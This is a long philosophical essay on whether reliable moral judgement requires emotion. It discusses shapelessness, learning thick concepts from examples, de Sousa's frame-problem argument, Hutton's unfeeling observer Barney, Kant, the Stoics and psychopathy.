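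Most philosophers accept supervenience, the view that if one act is cruel and another is not, the two must also differ in some non-evaluative way. A very long list could therefore, in principle, describe every cruel act in physical detail. According to the shapelessness thesis, even this list would have no pattern that a reader could use to work out the next act from the earlier ones.

Premise 2 is about understanding an evaluation, and it isn't obvious that this requires having the feelings that go with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the premise with an outsider who cannot even imaginatively enter into the sexual morality behind the word "lewd", but most outsiders are not so cut off. An atheist historian may be able to predict what a Puritan congregation would have called blasphemous, because she knows what they held sacred and why. McDowell allows for this in a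 note to *Virtue and Reason*, where he says that someone can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it has enough affinity with a way of thinking of her own.

The historian presumably reveres some things herself, though, and an agent that has never felt anything would have no such experience to start from. The outsider argument counts against that agent only with the further premise that nobody can understand an evaluative outlook without having had some feelings. Zagzebski's claim that nobody understands "pitiful" without having felt pity would supply that premise for one word, but the outsider argument gives someone who doubts her claim no reason to accept it.

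### Whether there must be a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people could not have learned moral words if shapelessness were true. Everyone learns "cruel" or "right" from a finite number of examples and then applies the word to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, they would not help the learner judge new cases.

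Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts describe every act completely, such as whether it caused pain and whether the agent had made a promise. That allows 1,048,576 different kinds of act, so a child who has heard verdicts on 10,000 of them has covered less than one per cent. If the remaining verdicts could fall in any way, half of the possibilities that fit what she has heard would make a particular new act cruel, and half would not. She could then judge the act no better than by tossing a coin, but children do much better than that.

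McDowell agrees that pupils get remarkably far on so little teaching, but he thinks that assuming a hidden formula makes this even more remarkable, because the pupil would then have to guess the right formula from a handful of examples. He prefers to say that, given a common human nature, teaching changes which similarities the pupil is sensitive to, which explains how she does better than chance. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need not disagree, since a child can respond to a pattern without formulating it, as she does with faces. They and McDowell disagree about whether the pattern she responds to is non-evaluative.

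A defender of shapelessness can say that cruel acts do have something in common, their cruelty, and that the child learns to see it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that shapelessness violates the platitude that a word applies to a thing because of how the thing is. Tsu (2012) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this objection in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

Whoever is right about that, the child has only sights, sounds, memories and her own reactions to go on. If she judges new cases correctly, her brain must be able to reach verdicts from these. The pattern may include her reactions, such as "whatever would make a person brought up like this wince". That description is psychological, not evaluative, so the pattern has a shape after all. But it is little use to a judge who can't tell what would make such a person wince. A judge without feelings would have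 to predict the wince from what it knew about people, as the dog's owner predicts the dog's fear. The argument about finite learners doesn't show how hard this would be.

Cases in which the verdict reverses as new facts come in don't settle the matter either, because both sides use them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe someone who judges an act wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again on learning that it cost many more lives. They take this as a simple example of how descriptive information leads people to a moral judgement. Kirchin's chocolate example has the same form, but he uses it to suggest that no description will ever be full enough.

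The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports that particularists, who think that moral judgement doesn't rest on general principles, also point out that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history and that no principle has won wide agreement. This is weak evidence for shapelessness, since children learn English even though nobody has written a complete grammar of it. Two opponents of particularism, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, argue that the best explanation of practical wisdom is that wise people have internalised a finite and manageable set of principles. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) answers that a particularist can explain how someone knows that a given act is right without assuming that the person has internalised such a set. That may be so for one act, but reliability means judging a long run of acts correctly,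 many of them unfamiliar, and that success needs more explaining.

### Whether shapelessness has anything to do with feeling

Väyrynen accepts that the thesis may be true for all anyone knows, but asks why it should matter. Plenty of non-evaluative words seem to be shapeless in the same sense. Even "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define in independent terms, and nobody can say what all painful things have in common without relying on an understanding of "painful". Biologists have a similar difficulty classifying bodily structures, because a structure can keep its role when the genes and processes underneath it change. Väyrynen concludes that if nothing else in the language can replace a word, evaluative or not, other descriptions won't fully capture how it is used.

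Väyrynen is arguing against certain conclusions in the theory of ethics, but his point also applies to the role of feeling. People learn "horse" without any particular feelings about horses. If "cruel" is shapeless only in the way that "horse" is, its shapelessness gives no reason to think that learning it requires pity or horror. ("Painful" supports this less well, since the people who understand it best have all been in pain.) His argument removes one reason for blaming an unfeeling outsider's failures with "cruel" on the lack of feeling, but it doesn't show that such an outsider would succeed.

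A follower of McDowell could accept the comparison and say that every word, including "horse" and "add", depends on a shared form of life. Väyrynen replies that this position is highly controversial and that most defenders of shapelessness show no sympathy for it. The position would also give feeling no special role in moral words.

Väyrynen adds that much apparent shapelessness comes from context. Old redwoods and old bumblebees have no age in common, but context sets a standard for each, and anything past it counts as old. He treats "selfish" similarly. Once context settles how much more other people must stand to gain before it is selfish to put oneself first, all selfish acts share the non-evaluative feature of exceeding that threshold, and a person could check for it without having the idea of selfishness. An unfeeling judge could then easily apply the standard, but it would still have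 to work out which standard a situation calls for. McDowell would say that this takes a virtuous person's sensitivity, so Väyrynen may only have moved the difficulty from applying the standard to choosing it.

Debbie Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, works out what someone must believe to hold that thick concepts are irreducibly thick, meaning that nobody can separate them into a thin evaluation and a description. She finds the outsider argument less powerful than its supporters think. It works against the simplest analysis of "tactful", on which a tactful act has certain non-evaluative features and is good because of them, since that analysis implies that an outsider could learn to spot those features. But a fixed set of features might make acts tactful even if the word's meaning gives only a rough idea of what sort they are, such as that they have to do with other people's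 feelings. An outsider would then be very unlikely to identify the set, even though it exists.

Context can also lead an outsider to misapply a word even when the concept isn't irreducibly thick. Roberts takes an example from Simon Blackburn, in which people who despise fatness say "fat" with a sneer but don't use the word that way of Pavarotti, because they admire him so much in other ways. An outsider who noticed that everyone they sneered at was fat would wrongly expect them to sneer at Pavarotti too.

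The defender of irreducible thickness has to go further and say that tactfulness is not a non-evaluative property at all, so an outsider could never find a non-evaluative description that matches it. Roberts makes this plausible with examples. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is impolite, but it may be tactful if he is about to make an embarrassing blunder. On this view, a judge must decide case by case which features make an act tactful, and that decision is already an evaluation. Calling an act tactful is also a distinct evaluation, rather than a way of calling it good and adding some description.

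Roberts admits that nobody has a conclusive argument for or against shapelessness. If the neutral features are there but hard to find, more examples will help an unfeeling judge. Otherwise it will have to evaluate, however many neutral descriptions it has. Her account doesn't say that evaluating requires feeling. An agent that treated a man's likely embarrassment as a reason to interrupt him might count as evaluating even if it felt nothing for him.

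### Ten remarks

Suppose that everyone who knows the people involved agrees on which of these ten remarks are unkind. Someone then writes a short list of rules. A remark is unkind if it insults the listener or finds fault with him, unless he asked for an opinion. All other remarks are not unkind.

| Remark | Setting | By the rules | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're useless." | A manager to a trainee who has dropped a tray | Unkind | Unkind |
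| "That coat makes you look ill." | A woman to her cousin, who hasn't asked | Unkind | Unkind |
| "Your singing spoiled the service." | A neighbour to a nervous soloist | Unkind | Unkind |
| "You'll never be good enough to get a job." | A father to his unemployed son | Unkind | Unkind |
| "The second chapter drags." | A reader to a novelist who wanted comments | Not unkind | Not unkind |
| "The train leaves at six." | One traveller to another | Not unkind | Not unkind |
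| "I was sorry to hear about your father." | A colleague to a man in mourning | Not unkind | Not unkind |
| "Come and sit with us." | A pupil to a newcomer | Not unkind | Not unkind |
| "You clown." | A man to his oldest friend, who has locked himself out again and is laughing about it | Unkind | Not unkind |
| "You must be so proud of your sister." | A woman to a friend who, as she knows, has just failed the exam that her sister passed | Not unkind | Unkind |

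The rules get eight cases right and miss the two in which the setting suggests a different judgment from the words alone. Amending the rules doesn't help for long. An exception for old friends would deal with "You clown", but it would also excuse the same words on the day the friend lost his job through carelessness. A rule against praising a woman's sister to her when the woman has just failed would condemn the speaker even if the woman had coached her sister for months and could talk of nothing else.

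Suppose a learner without feelings studies a million remarks, each with its setting and the agreed verdict. It could learn that teasing between friends is usually harmless when the mishap is small and the listener is laughing, but hurts when the loss is serious and recent. It could also learn that praise for someone else stings when the listener has just failed at the same thing. These are facts about what hurts people and what speakers know. The learner can use them even if nothing hurts it and it can't put them into words.

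An agent without emotions could not recover what the examples leave out. Suppose the record includes the remark about the sister 100 times, always in the same words, but omits whether the speaker knew about the exam. If 30 of the remarks were unkind, the best policy is to answer "not unkind" every time, which will be wrong 30 times. A reader with ordinary feelings and only the same record could do no better.

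Records of what people say are also misleading because, as Väyrynen notes in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, speakers sometimes withhold an applicable word if using it would mislead or be out of place. A learner that took their silence to mean that the word did not apply would learn when it is polite to call people unkind rather than which people are unkind.

New kinds of cases are harder for the learner. A son says to his mother, "I've wiped that old greeting off your answering machine for you," knowing that his father recorded it a month before he died. Suppose none of the million examples mentions an answering machine. A reader who imagines being the widow may feel the loss at once. The learner might also recognize the loss if its examples include widows who keep a husband's coat or letters, and it has learned from them that bereaved people treasure traces of the dead. But, as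 with the number series, the examples also fit a second pattern, that widows like to keep old clothes and paper. If the learner has picked up that pattern instead, it will judge that the son did nothing wrong.

An unfeeling learner could distinguish the groupings with more examples, such as a widow who is glad to be rid of her husband's tax returns. So in a case like this, feeling lets a human reader find the right grouping from very few examples, while the unfeeling learner would need many more. The learner would be weakest on experiences that people rarely describe.

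### What a finite mind attends to

Somebody has already selected the facts in the table. For example, the setting for the remark about the sister includes the exam but not the colour of the curtains. Outside a table, a judge has to select the facts, and Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that human beings rely on emotion to do this.

His argument starts from the frame problem. In artificial intelligence, this was originally the problem of telling a program what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Philosophers took up a wider version, which is how a thinker with limited time can use the relevant part of what it knows without first checking every part for relevance. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a story about robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery,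 but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it sits outside the room identifying thousands of them to ignore.

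Logic can't help the robots, because it determines which conclusions follow but not which are worth drawing. De Sousa suggests that emotions limit what we consider. Each one makes some facts stand out, prompts certain questions and inferences, and keeps the rest out of mind. A frightened man looks for the door and doesn't think about the wallpaper. Similarly, a woman who feels for her friend thinks of the failed exam before she says anything about the sister, without having to search through everything she knows about the family.

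This is a good reason to think that something has to narrow a judge's attention before reasoning begins, but a weaker reason to think that only emotion could. Practice makes a proofreader notice a misspelt word, and she may feel nothing about it. De Sousa's defenders can answer that practice helps her only while the task stays the same, whereas fear will make her stop reading if she smells smoke. But a smoke alarm, which has no feelings, would interrupt her too. The argument requires a state that can interrupt any task and redirect the search, and a functional emotion state could do that whether or not anyone felt it.

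Emotion also can't find what is relevant by itself. Fear would have saved the first robot only if the robot had already recognized the bomb on the wagon as a danger, so some relevant facts have to be picked out before the emotion starts. And an emotion can keep other relevant facts from being considered. An angry man may never think of the facts that would excuse the person he is angry with.

### What each view predicts

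These views lead to different expectations of a system that learns from examples and has no feelings. Someone who accepts shapelessness and thinks that grasping an evaluative outlook takes feeling should expect the system to do well on cases like those it has seen but to make baffling mistakes on others, like writing 1004 after 1000 when adding 2. More examples would correct particular mistakes but would not prevent new ones. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, mistakes should become rarer as the system gets more examples and fuller descriptions. If Väyrynen is right, the system should apply "cruel" about as well as it applies non-moral words of similar complexity, as long as it has the context.

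Irreducible thickness is harder to test. McDowell's outsider had only non-evaluative features to go on, whereas a system that learns from human writing also has examples of "cruel" used alongside "spiteful" and "callous", and of people arguing about which word fits. If the system did well, Roberts could say that it had acquired the evaluative concept, with or without feelings. A proper test would have to remove every evaluative word from the examples except the verdict, and children don't learn "cruel" under those conditions either.

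De Sousa's argument instead predicts trouble with picking out which details matter. The person who writes a test case has already done this, and usually has emotions. A system might therefore do as well as people on written remarks like the ten above and still miss the patient's late laugh in a real hospital room, where the drip, the television and the visitor's shoes are as visible as the sheet.

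## Thought experiments about observers who feel nothing

A visitor who misses the patient's late laugh lacks a fact he needs. Philosophers have also imagined an observer who notices and understands everything but has no feelings about it. If he would still judge worse than other people, feelings must do more than help us notice things. Hutton's *Moral Experience* (2022) describes such an observer, called Barney.

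### Fred, Barney and Wilma

Hutton starts with Fred, a character the philosopher Richard Werner invented in 1983. Fred is a convinced utilitarian who has read the objection that utilitarianism would permit slavery wherever it did more good than harm. He accepts this, thinking that slavery is unjustifiable in most actual societies but would be justified in a few cases. Then he watches *Roots*, the 1977 television series about slavery in America. He decides that slavery is obviously wrong and gives up utilitarianism because it implies otherwise.

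Hutton argues that Fred can't have inferred his new belief from his old ones, because it contradicts them and he had already worked out what they implied. The series probably didn't just remind him of an abstract principle either, since he had thought carefully about slavery and the principles that bear on it. So Fred has had what Hutton calls a moral experience, which is whatever mental state people base a moral belief on when they learn it from what they live through, without inference or rational intuition.

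Hutton varies the case to find out what kind of state this is. Fred presumably felt horror and anguish as he watched, and some hope at the end. Barney shares Fred's beliefs and watches the same episodes. He understands what the characters want and how they suffer, but he feels nothing and remains a utilitarian. Wilma also begins as a utilitarian, but she reads Alex Haley's novel instead of watching the series. She feels what Fred felt and changes her mind as he did.

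Hutton observes that Fred's moral experience comes with an emotional reaction. He also observes that the experience disappears if we take the emotion away, as with Barney, but remains if we keep the emotion and take away any sight or sound of the events, as with Wilma. He thinks the best explanation is that moral experiences consist of emotions.

Hutton's other cases have the same structure. Pius, whom he borrows from the philosopher David McNaughton, condemns all sex outside marriage. He comes to admire the couple next door and then learns that they aren't married, because one of them can't get a divorce. He finds he can't condemn them and gives up his general view. Hutton adds Benedict, who has the same principles and the same neighbours but never warms to them. When Benedict learns that the couple aren't married, he concludes that they are living in sin. Hutton thinks Pius would still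 have changed his mind if he had never met the couple but had grown just as fond of them by letter.

In Gilbert Harman's example, you come round a corner and see some young hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You don't have to work out that this is wrong. Hutton points out that some people who lack emotional empathy can hurt animals without feeling that they are doing wrong. He compares them to Frank, the narrator of Iain Banks's novel *The Wasp Factory*, who describes in great detail and without emotion how he burned a family of rabbits.

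Hutton admits that the cat case is weaker evidence than Fred's, because a quick inference could also explain the verdict. Väyrynen (2017) defends such an explanation in *Doubts about Moral Perception*. On his account, most people already believe that causing pointless suffering is wrong. They infer the verdict from this belief out of habit, without noticing, and the belief also helps determine what revolts them. Väyrynen is arguing against the idea that people literally perceive wrongness, and he agrees that a normal observer would feel revulsion. But if the belief explains both the verdict and the revulsion, someone who had only the belief could reach the verdict just as fast.

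### What the three observations support

Philosophers who think that people perceive wrongness also argue from observers like Barney. In *Moral Perception and the Contents of Experience*, Preston Werner (2016) compares people who lack emotional empathy with everyone else, and argues that the two groups experience some moral situations differently. Assuming that there are moral facts and that people can know them, he thinks the best explanation is that ordinary people's experience represents badness. But the same difference would appear if ordinary people simply had a feeling that the others lacked. Hutton notes in his later paper that Werner grants this.

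A defender of moral perception could still say that Fred's horror caused him to perceive slavery as wrong. Hutton replies that this adds an unnecessary step, because horror already represents its object as bad. The explanation also fits Wilma's case poorly, since she perceived no slavery.

In *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, McGrath (2025) objects to this use of Wilma. Suppose Alice watches a film of *The Scarlet Letter* and Betty reads the novel, and both come to believe that Hester wears a scarlet letter. Betty never saw the letter, but nobody would infer from this that experiences of colour aren't visual. People can learn what colour something is without the kind of experience that reveals colour best, and McGrath thinks moral beliefs can also have more than one source. On her view, feelings help people judge events they witness, but people can make justified judgements without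 those feelings.

McGrath is willing to grant that Fred's emotion explains why he changed his mind and Barney did not. This matters more for reliability than what moral experience consists of, because it suggests that Barney can't correct a mistake that Fred can.

### Whether Barney could change his mind

Hutton stipulates that Barney keeps his theory, utilitarianism. To support the realism of this, Hutton cites Preston Werner's claim that people without emotional empathy struggle to judge that an act is wrong regardless of what an authority says, unless they have rules to apply. Barney has utilitarianism as a rule, so he would presumably go on applying it.

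The claim about real people doesn't quite fit Barney, who feels nothing at all. People who lack emotional empathy don't share other people's feelings, but they may have their own. One of them might watch *Roots* and be angry with the slave owners. Also, someone who needs a rule to judge may still be able to replace that rule with another.

Hutton doesn't deny that the series might teach Barney facts about the inner lives of enslaved people. Barney could then draw new conclusions from his old principles, for example about reparations. Suppose he had assumed that enslaved parents got used to losing their children, and *Roots* persuades him that they didn't. He would raise his estimate of the suffering and reach better verdicts with the same theory, because slavery would pass his test in fewer cases.

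Barney could also learn from Fred. Hutton accepts that people without emotional empathy can find out from others that it is wrong to harm animals. If many thoughtful viewers tell Barney that slavery would be wrong whatever its benefits, and he has found these people right before, he has some reason to doubt his theory. He would be like a man with no sense of smell who asks his wife whether the milk is off. This works only while there are people with feelings to ask and he can tell whose feelings to trust.

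Barney could also change his mind by finding a contradiction in his beliefs. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon thinks Fred must have unknowingly held anti-utilitarian principles all along and changed his view by working out the conflict. Hutton considers it uncharitable to accuse everyone who abandons an ethical view of having contradicted themselves beforehand. But many people hold conflicting beliefs, and Barney could discover a conflict in his own without feeling anything.

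Say that he is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 99 per cent confident that it is always wrong to convict an innocent man to calm a mob. Then he realises that these can't both be true. If he treats them as independent opinions and rules out only the combination in which both are true, three possibilities remain:

- utilitarianism is true and the conviction can be right: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
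- utilitarianism is false and the conviction is always wrong: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099
- utilitarianism is false and the conviction can be right: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

These add up to 0.109. His confidence in utilitarianism should therefore fall to 0.009/0.109, or about 8 per cent, while his confidence about the innocent man falls only to about 91 per cent. Barney would give up his theory, as Fred did. But if he had started 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and 90 per cent sure about the innocent man, the same reasoning would have led him to keep the theory and accept the conviction.

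Barney can work out by reasoning that he must give up one of his beliefs, but which one he gives up depends on how confident he was in each to begin with. Other people may be so sure that convicting the innocent man is wrong because the thought of it appals them. Barney would need another source for his confidence, such as what his parents taught him. The main danger for a judge like him is that, without such a source, he could hold a consistent but mistaken theory indefinitely.

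### Whether Fred should have changed his mind

Most readers share Fred's new belief, but he had little evidence for it. *Roots* is about slavery in America, which Fred presumably condemned already, because his theory permitted slavery only where the good outweighed the harm. Hutton describes a society that meets this condition when he discusses Wilma. Its slaves take drugs that remove their physical and emotional pain, and their work greatly benefits everyone else. Horror at the rapes and mutilations in *Roots* is not much evidence about a society where nobody suffers.

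Perhaps Fred was horrified that one person could own another, which would also be true in the society with the drugs. If so, his horror is relevant to the disputed cases. But the scenes that horrified him involved both pain and ownership, and he would have to think about them further to find out which feature he was reacting to.

*The Birth of a Nation* (1915), D. W. Griffith's adaptation of Thomas Dixon's novel *The Clansman*, was made to arouse sympathy for the Ku Klux Klan, which it presents as heroic. A man who believes in equal rights might watch it, fear for the white characters, feel relief when the Klan rides in, and leave the cinema believing that black people should not have the vote. An unfeeling viewer who started with the same beliefs would keep them. A reader of the novel might feel the same fear and relief and draw the same conclusion as the man in the cinema.

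All three of Hutton's observations apply to this man as much as to Fred. Barney would make neither Fred's discovery nor the other man's mistake. The observations suggest that feelings can change moral beliefs that argument has left unchanged, but not that the changes are usually for the better.

Hutton considers a viewer with different feelings, a white supremacist who watches *Roots* and approves of what the slave owners do. He sets this viewer aside by comparing the case to a broken window. To find out whether a rock broke it, we ask what would have happened if nothing had hit it, not what would have happened if a boot had. That is a sensible way to find out what caused Fred's change of mind, but anyone who wants to know whether people with feelings are reliable judges also has to consider viewers like the white supremacist.

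### A teacher who no longer minds

Hutton also imagines a different sort of case, which threatens his theory from the other side. Mr Jaded is a teacher who can always tell when a pupil is being rude, but can't say what rude acts have in common. He used to get angry about them, but after years in the classroom he feels nothing and calmly sends the pupil to the headteacher. Mr Jaded seems to have moral experiences without any emotion.

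Hutton suggests that Mr Jaded may have emotions that he can't detect. Psychologists can show people an upsetting picture for about 25 milliseconds, too briefly for them to be aware of it. Some then frown or sweat as though upset but report no feeling, and such unnoticed reactions can change how much people think a drink is worth. Alternatively, Mr Jaded may be making inferences after all, either by relying on principles that he can't put into words or by comparing each new remark with ones that he judged rude when rudeness still bothered him.

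Either suggestion would save the theory that moral experiences are emotions, but neither gives a reason to think that a judge without feelings would be unreliable. If the teacher has a reaction that directs his judgement but that he doesn't feel, it is a functional emotion state, and an agent with no felt emotions could have one too. If he is comparing new remarks with old ones, he judges rudeness well while feeling nothing, so the operational claim is false of him. The developmental claim may still be true, since he minded rudeness when he was learning to spot it. A trainee without feelings would have to use other teachers' verdicts instead.

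### How far feelings can be trusted

Hutton also replies to philosophers who doubt that anyone can know moral truths through emotion. Some of them argue that an emotion always depends on what a person already perceives or believes, so it can't justify anything that those perceptions and beliefs don't. Hutton favours an answer from the philosopher Robert Cowan. Fred's horror counts only if his information about slavery is accurate, but it can then be fresh evidence about how bad slavery is.

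Others ask how feelings could track moral facts. Hutton answers that certain clusters of non-moral facts predict moral ones very accurately, and that a person's emotional dispositions can mirror those patterns. This may well be right, but it could undermine the view that feelings are indispensable, because an unfeeling learner with enough examples might mirror the same patterns, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect.

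The most obvious worry is that moods, phobias and other irrelevant things affect our emotions. Hutton mentions three replies. A sensible judge may learn when to distrust her feelings and withhold judgement, or perhaps only exceptionally virtuous people can get moral knowledge from emotion. Catherine Elgin suggests treating emotions as starting points, which people correct as they bring their beliefs into line with one another.

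In his later paper Hutton develops the idea of learning when to distrust one's feelings, and argues that a person can form reliable beliefs from fairly unreliable emotions. Suppose that 70 of a woman's next 100 emotional reactions fit their objects and 30 don't. In 24 of the 30 she notices a reason for distrust, such as having slept badly or having always disliked the man she is reacting to. She also wrongly distrusts ten of the fitting reactions. She forms beliefs from the remaining 66 reactions, and 60 of those beliefs are true, so about 91 per cent of her beliefs are right although only 70 per cent of her feelings were.

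But she has reached no verdict in the other 34 cases, and she won't be a reliable judge unless she has some other way to decide them. Noticing that someone has slept badly doesn't require a feeling either. Barney could check Fred's reactions in the same way before relying on them.

### Attention without emotion

If good moral perception were just well-trained attention, an unfeeling observer would only need to look at the right things. Vance and Werner attribute Joan's advantage on the subway to such attention. They think our perceptual systems tend to pick out the features that make a moral difference, such as a wince, and that this affects our judgments and decisions, but they don't claim that anyone perceives wrongness itself.

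Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, about as briefly as people can see them. Participants identified moral words, such as "victim" and "justice", faster and more often than other words of similar length and frequency. The moral words were also more emotive, but this didn't fully account for the difference. In another experiment, people saw neutral faces with captions such as "threw a chair at his classmate". The experimenters later removed the captions and showed a different picture to each eye, so that people were usually aware of only one picture at a time. People saw the faces of the supposed wrongdoers for longer than the other faces.

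These results suggest that moral information attracts attention, but they don't show that attention improves moral judgement. An experiment on generosity comes closer to showing that attention affects what people do. Participants had to decide quickly whether to accept various divisions of money between themselves and a stranger. Those who looked first at the stranger's share chose differently from those who looked first at their own, even when the experimenters randomly chose which share they saw first. So attention can influence generosity, but the more generous choice wasn't necessarily the right one, and the participants presumably had ordinary feelings.

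Hutton replies that attention can't account for changes like Fred's. He takes a real example from Leo Tolstoy's *A Confession*. As a young man, Tolstoy believed capital punishment was sometimes justified because it helped society progress. Then he watched an execution in Paris, heard the severed heads thump into the box, and became certain that no theory of progress could justify this. Tolstoy already knew how a guillotine kills, and Hutton argues that if he had merely attended more closely to such facts, he would have kept applying his old theory to them. His horror could make him give up the theory because it contradicted the theory.

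Attention also can't reveal facts that aren't visible in the situation. Hutton's example is a remark with a coded racial meaning, which a listener can recognise only if he knows some recent history and how people talk. An unfeeling observer could learn the history by reading. But he would still judge the remark by the moral beliefs he already had, and if those were as mistaken as the young Tolstoy's, closer attention wouldn't correct them.

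It is also unclear what directs attention to the right things. *Seeing Wrongness* (2024) raises this problem for the attentional account, and also argues that most of the experimental evidence reflects thinking rather than perception. Hutton argues that emotion directs attention. When a man starts to get angry at a remark, his anger keeps his attention on the speaker. He may then notice her wry smile, realise that she was teasing, and calm down.

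Wayne Wu agrees that many claims about moral perception are better understood as claims about attention. He describes what he calls attunement, a readiness to attend to something. A mother may be attuned to her baby's cry while asleep and feeling nothing. If attunement can exist without emotion, Barney could have it. He would then notice the wry smile or the wince as soon as anyone else did, although he might still have the wrong theory about what to do next.

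### Kant's philanthropist and the Stoic sage

Other philosophers have imagined people with little or no feeling who judge well. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who took pleasure in helping people until grief over his own troubles extinguished his sympathy. He makes himself help them anyway, simply because it is his duty. According to Kant, his helping now has genuine moral worth for the first time.

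Kant is explaining what makes an action deserve moral credit, so he assumes that the man can tell who needs help. The man may be relying on what he learned when he still felt sympathy. Kant also mentions someone who is cold by temperament and indifferent to suffering. This person would be a better test case, but Kant again assumes that he knows his duty.

Kant's man also has some feeling. He respects the moral law, and Kant calls this respect, on its subjective side, moral feeling. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead. He also advises people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the sympathy they feel there may lead them to do what the thought of duty alone would not.

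Barbara Herman, a modern defender of Kant, gives an example of how sympathy can mislead. Late at night, a kind-hearted person sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and feels moved to help, but the man with the load may be a thief. Herman also says that people learn "rules of moral salience" as they grow up, which alert them to features that call for moral thought, such as another person's need. If Kant's grieving man has learned such rules, they would explain how he can notice someone in trouble without being moved by it.

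McGrath discusses a real person in a similar position. Maria von Herbert, who had studied Kant's ethics closely, wrote to him that she felt a vast emptiness and that nothing attracted her. McGrath stipulates that Maria understands both what morality requires and why. She compares Maria to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows everything that books can teach about colour but has only ever lived in a black-and-white room. McGrath thinks that Maria, like Mary, lacks some knowledge, because the things that matter morally no longer catch her attention and she has no feelings to help her recognise, for example, that an act is cruel.

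If Maria understood what morality required in every situation, she couldn't miss anything that would affect her verdicts. So her understanding must be more general. She might know exactly why cruelty is wrong and still walk past a parent hitting a child without recognizing it as cruel. Her letter is evidence of despair, but not of how often she made that sort of mistake.

The Stoics went further than Kant and described a sage who has no passions and never errs. They held that a passion such as fear or distress involves the false judgement that something other than virtue or vice is truly good or bad. A man in despair over lost money, for example, mistakes money for a real good. The sage does have "good feelings", namely joy, caution and a rational kind of wishing, which includes goodwill towards other people, but he feels nothing that corresponds to distress. The Stoics counted pity as a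 form of distress, so Seneca says in *On Clemency* that the sage won't pity a shipwrecked man but will give him a hand.

The Stoic sage feels no pity but has other feelings, so he is a poor example of a judge without emotions. The Stoics also define him as someone who judges correctly. Whether a real person would judge better by being like him depends on whether the Stoics are right about what is good and bad. In their view, distress involves judging that something bad has happened. If a child's death really is bad, that judgement is true, and someone who feels no distress at the death may have failed to make it.

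### Feelings as stand-ins for reasons

Michael Brady's view, which Kauppinen reports, lets us give Fred's horror some weight without treating it as conclusive. In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Brady points out that people are rarely satisfied with an emotion in the way they are with what they see. A woman frightened by a noise downstairs at night wants to find out what made it. Her fear keeps her attention on the noise and leads her to look for reasons that would show whether the fear is justified. Until she finds them, her fear stands in for a reason to think she is in danger. If she discovers a burglar, his presence is her reason, and she no longer needs to cite her fear.

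On this view, Fred would have been hasty to give up utilitarianism just because he was horrified. His horror was a reason to reopen the question. He might then have found a better reason, such as that slavery lets an owner do what he likes with another person, even if he happens to treat her well. That reason applies to the society with the drugs too, so he would have learned which feature of slavery he was reacting to. Brady thinks emotions are valuable because they lead people to this sort of understanding, not just to a correct verdict.

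If Fred told Barney his reason, Barney could consider it without being horrified. He might not have looked for it himself, since nothing in *Roots* made him dissatisfied with his theory. A habit of re-examining his principles whenever thoughtful people objected would partly make up for this. But he might also understand Fred's reason and give it no weight, because by his theory only happiness and suffering count. He would need to connect it with some other belief, perhaps that he himself would object to belonging to someone. Fred's reason could then make Barney dissatisfied with his theory, as horror did for Fred.

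### What imagined cases can establish

Imagined cases can separate things that usually go together. People who witness cruelty ordinarily feel something about it, but the case of Wilma shows that someone could see it and feel nothing. Such cases can also reveal what a theory implies. Given the case of Mr Jaded, for instance, anyone who thinks moral experience consists of emotion has to allow for emotions that people don't notice, or for inferences that they can't explain. A coherent story about an unfeeling judge is enough to cast doubt on the constitutive claim, unless the "inverted commas" reply works.

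These thought experiments are much less useful for finding out how an unfeeling person would actually judge. Kant's grieving man sees what he ought to do and Barney doesn't, but in both cases the philosopher chose the outcome. The two stories are also compatible, because Kant's man applies a principle he already accepts, whereas Barney would have to give one up. An unfeeling agent might be good at applying principles and bad at replacing them.

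Readers also bring their own feelings to these stories. Someone who finds Barney's calm chilling may conclude that he is a bad judge of slavery, although her reaction shows only that she wouldn't want him as a friend. And because she is already sure that slavery is wrong, she is unlikely to ask what would happen if Barney's original principles were right and the film were wrong.

A fairer test would use real viewers and both films. A hundred people like Fred and a hundred like Barney, all holding a mistaken principle, would watch *Roots*. Another hundred of each, all holding a sound principle, would watch *The Birth of a Nation*. If 30 Freds gave up the mistaken principle, 40 gave up the sound one, and the Barneys all kept theirs, 100 of the 200 Barneys would end up with sound principles, compared with 90 of the 200 Freds. If instead 40 Freds gave up the mistaken principle and 30 gave up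 the sound one, 110 Freds would end up with sound principles.

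## Psychopathy: moral judgement with little empathy or guilt

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, compared one intelligent patient to a colour-blind man. The patient could use words such as "goodness" and "horror" and claim to understand them, but had no way of discovering that he didn't. Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* traces the idea that such people can't tell right from wrong back to the eighteenth-century physician Benjamin Rush, and lists many recent philosophers, including Prinz, who have relied on it.

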